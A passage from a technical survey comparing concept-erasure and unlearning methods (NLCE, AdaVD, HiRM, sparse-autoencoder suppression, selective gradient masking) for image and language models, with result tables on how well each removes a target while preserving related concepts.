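ESD is the fairest comparison because it removed about as much as NLCE. NLCE kept more than twice as many of the other breeds recognizable as ESD did. But it still drew the erased breeds in a quarter of the pictures, which may be too many for a developer with a legal reason to remove them.

Surprisingly, NLCE preserved other breeds better after erasing ten breeds (91.9%) than after erasing one (76% or 79%, depending on the breed). This is probably because the version for several targets first checks which targets the prompt mentions, directly or through similar words, and applies only the matching edits. A prompt for a kept breed may therefore trigger no edit. If so, much of the 91.9% is due to this check, and testing ten targets without it would better show how well the edit itself is contained.

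AdaVD kept 60% to 61% of other breeds recognizable whether it erased one breed or ten, and SPM's figures were almost as constant. If the edits caused the whole loss, erasing ten breeds should do more damage than erasing one. Some of the loss may come from a difference in how the researchers generated the pictures. Running the unaltered model again with different seeds would show how far below 100% its score falls without any erasure.

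The test on celebrities is better suited to regional methods. In each test, one person was to be removed and another kept in the same picture. When Bill Clinton was the target, the other person was recognizable in 59% of pictures with UCE, 82% with AdaVD, 95% with GLoCE and 97% with NLCE. All four methods removed Clinton almost completely. GLoCE thus protected another face in the same picture well, even though it damaged other breeds of dog. Limiting an edit to one region protects whatever lies outside it, but when a prompt is for a beagle alone, that related breed is in the region the edit might change.

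### Editing one layer of the text encoder

HiRM, Lee and colleagues' method, changes only the first of the 12 blocks in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Its training signal comes from the last block because a signal from an early block damaged the model much more.

Both versions change the same block, so restricting the edit to one block is not enough to contain the damage. When the signal came from the last block, the share of nude pictures generated from a set of risky prompts fell from 24.8% to 2.5%, while the score for matching everyday captions fell only from 31.0 to 30.1.

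The signal mattered less for painting styles and objects. Lee and colleagues used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 51 styles and 20 kinds of objects, and removed one style or object at a time. The results are for the version of HiRM that redirects the target to a chosen substitute. Diff-QuickFix edits the same block with an equation.

| Method | Styles removed | Other styles kept | Objects removed | Other objects kept |
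|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

Both text-encoder methods preserved much more than UCE and ESD at similar levels of removal. HiRM was no better than the simpler Diff-QuickFix at preserving styles and objects, so its main advantage is with nudity.

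These scores don't show how HiRM treats close neighbors, because they average over objects as different as cats, dogs, flames, sandwiches and waterfalls.

Two other experiments suggest that the damage does concentrate on similar concepts. When Lee and colleagues averaged separate edits for six styles, recognition of other styles was only 65.6%, while recognition of objects stayed at 98.8%. They attribute the low style score to this simple way of combining the edits.

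They also paired a text encoder edited against nudity with an image generator from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.5% to 79.3%, although how well images matched everyday captions barely changed. Nudity and celebrities' faces have little in common except that both involve pictures of people.

An edited text encoder can be moved to another model that uses the same encoder. Lee and colleagues put an encoder edited with HiRM into Flux without further training, and the share of nude pictures on one set of hostile prompts fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. Removal was probably incomplete because Flux also reads the prompt with a second text encoder, which HiRM doesn't change. The pictures matched everyday captions as well as before, but the test did not cover related concepts.

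Language models have no separate text encoder, so a developer has to find the right layers or components some other way. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) found that the robustness of unlearning differed greatly with the method used to find the components to train.

### Switching individual features off

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer target than a whole layer. It is a small network that researchers train to describe a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activation vector h, it computes

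feature strengths f = max(0, Eh + b)

reconstruction = Df + c

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c to minimize

|h − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term makes the description accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of D is a direction in the model's representation space, and researchers can often interpret it by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it.

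To suppress feature i, a program changes the activation while the model runs:

new h = h − (fᵢ + m) × Dᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the feature's direction. Setting m = 0 switches the feature off, and a larger m pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The program can leave h unchanged whenever the feature is inactive. A neighbor that doesn't activate the feature is then unaffected, even if its vector points partly along Dᵢ.

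Farrell and colleagues tried this in 2024 on two small Gemma models from Google, using the WMDP biology questions. Setting features to zero had little effect, so the researchers had to set them to negative values. Suppressing a single feature this way could stop a model from correctly answering some of the questions, with little damage outside biology. But when they suppressed several features to cover more topics, the side effects were as large as RMU's or larger. Measuring damage outside biology also doesn't show whether the models kept their knowledge of harmless biology, which is where the related concepts are.

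Muhamed and colleagues reported better results in 2025 with a method that intervenes only when enough of a text activates the chosen features. It balanced forgetting and general ability better than leading methods that change weights. As with NLCE, part of the improvement probably comes from choosing when to intervene. A harmless question about viruses could still activate the features often enough to trigger the suppression.

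SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to image models. It picks features that respond to the target much more than to other concepts, then reverses them during generation. It outperformed earlier methods on UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark Lee and colleagues used, but that benchmark averages results over many dissimilar objects. Nobody seems to have compared how much sparse features and weight edits damage closely related concepts when both remove the target equally well, in either kind of model, so it is unclear whether the more precise method does less damage to those concepts.

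An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, for example one for influenza, one for viruses in the news and one for laboratory methods, which makes precise suppression harder. Suppressing only the influenza feature leaves much of the subject intact, and suppressing all the features affects more harmless text. If ten features each respond to a different 2% of ordinary medical text, suppressing all ten affects 20% of it.

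An autoencoder may also learn a single feature that responds both to making a virus more dangerous and to designing a vaccine, so suppressing that feature affects both. A larger autoencoder might separate the two, but it might also split other concepts further. Autoencoders are trained to describe activations with few features, so those features may not match the distinctions a safety policy needs.

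### Reserving weights for the subject during training

The methods so far have to find the target in a finished model. Selective gradient masking, introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), instead gives the subject its own weights from the start. The experiment on entanglement described earlier used the same technique, but Wybitul and colleagues did not delete the reserved weights. They describe how the program treats each part of the training data when biology is the unwanted subject:

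| Training text | What the model does | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | Runs normally | Only the reserved weights |
| A random tenth of other articles | Runs with the reserved part switched off | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining articles | Runs normally | All weights |

Training on the articles in the middle row gets the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes the biology knowledge stored in them.

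Selective gradient masking could work better than filtering. If a developer filters out only the biology articles, the model will still learn some biology from articles on medicine. If the developer also filters out medicine, the model loses a neighboring subject. With selective gradient masking, the weights reserved for biology tend to absorb the unlabeled biology in medical articles too, because they already handle the subject.

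*Beyond Data Filtering* tested this on a language model trained on Wikipedia and compared the results with those of two data filters. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and the environment. At any given prediction error on subjects close to biology, or on general knowledge, selective gradient masking produced a higher error on biology itself than either filter did. It also removed biology knowledge and preserved other knowledge better than an earlier version of the technique.

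This is good evidence that a developer can remove a subject with less damage to related subjects than filtering causes, although the model had only 254 million parameters. But the comparison used prediction error on articles, so it doesn't show how well the model could still answer a question about vaccines. The developer must also choose the subject before training, so reserving weights can't fix an existing image model that an artist complains about.

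In a related approach, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put different categories of dangerous knowledge in separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. A company could turn on a virology module for a trusted laboratory and keep it off for everyone else. They found that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one such model could approximate several models, each trained with a different category filtered out.

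Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not tested the method at the scale of its strongest models or used it in its products. The company also cautions that some abilities with both harmful and harmless uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### The approaches compared

The results in this table come from different tests, so they do not show which approach is best.

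| Approach | Access needed | Where it acts | Result for neighbors | Removal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | Activations during generation | Cross-attention values | Mickey's FID 5.7 after erasing Snoopy | Snoopy's match 28.5 → 20.3 | Also removes shared features |
| CARE | Activations and a few kept concepts | Cross-attention values | Mickey's FID 4.4, but a worse prompt match | Snoopy's match 28.5 → 19.4 | Depends heavily on γ and the kept concepts |
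| PARSE | Activations and the model's vocabulary | Cross-attention values | One example of a surviving tow truck | Attack restores garbage trucks 9% of the time | Few scores for close neighbors |
| NLCE | Activations and a list of neighbors | Cross-attention, then picture regions | 91.9% of kept dog breeds recognized | 26.8% of erased breeds still recognized | Incomplete removal; runs the network twice per step |
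| HiRM | Text encoder's weights | First block of the text encoder | 97.8% of other objects recognized, most of them dissimilar | 96.2% of objects removed | Combined edits damage similar concepts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations and a trained autoencoder | Individual features | No comparison on close neighbors at equal removal | Single features removed only some biology answers | Features split and mix concepts |
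| Selective gradient masking | Full training run | Reserved weights | Better trade-off than filtering on subjects close to biology | Higher biology error than filtering at equal damage | Developer must choose the subject before training |
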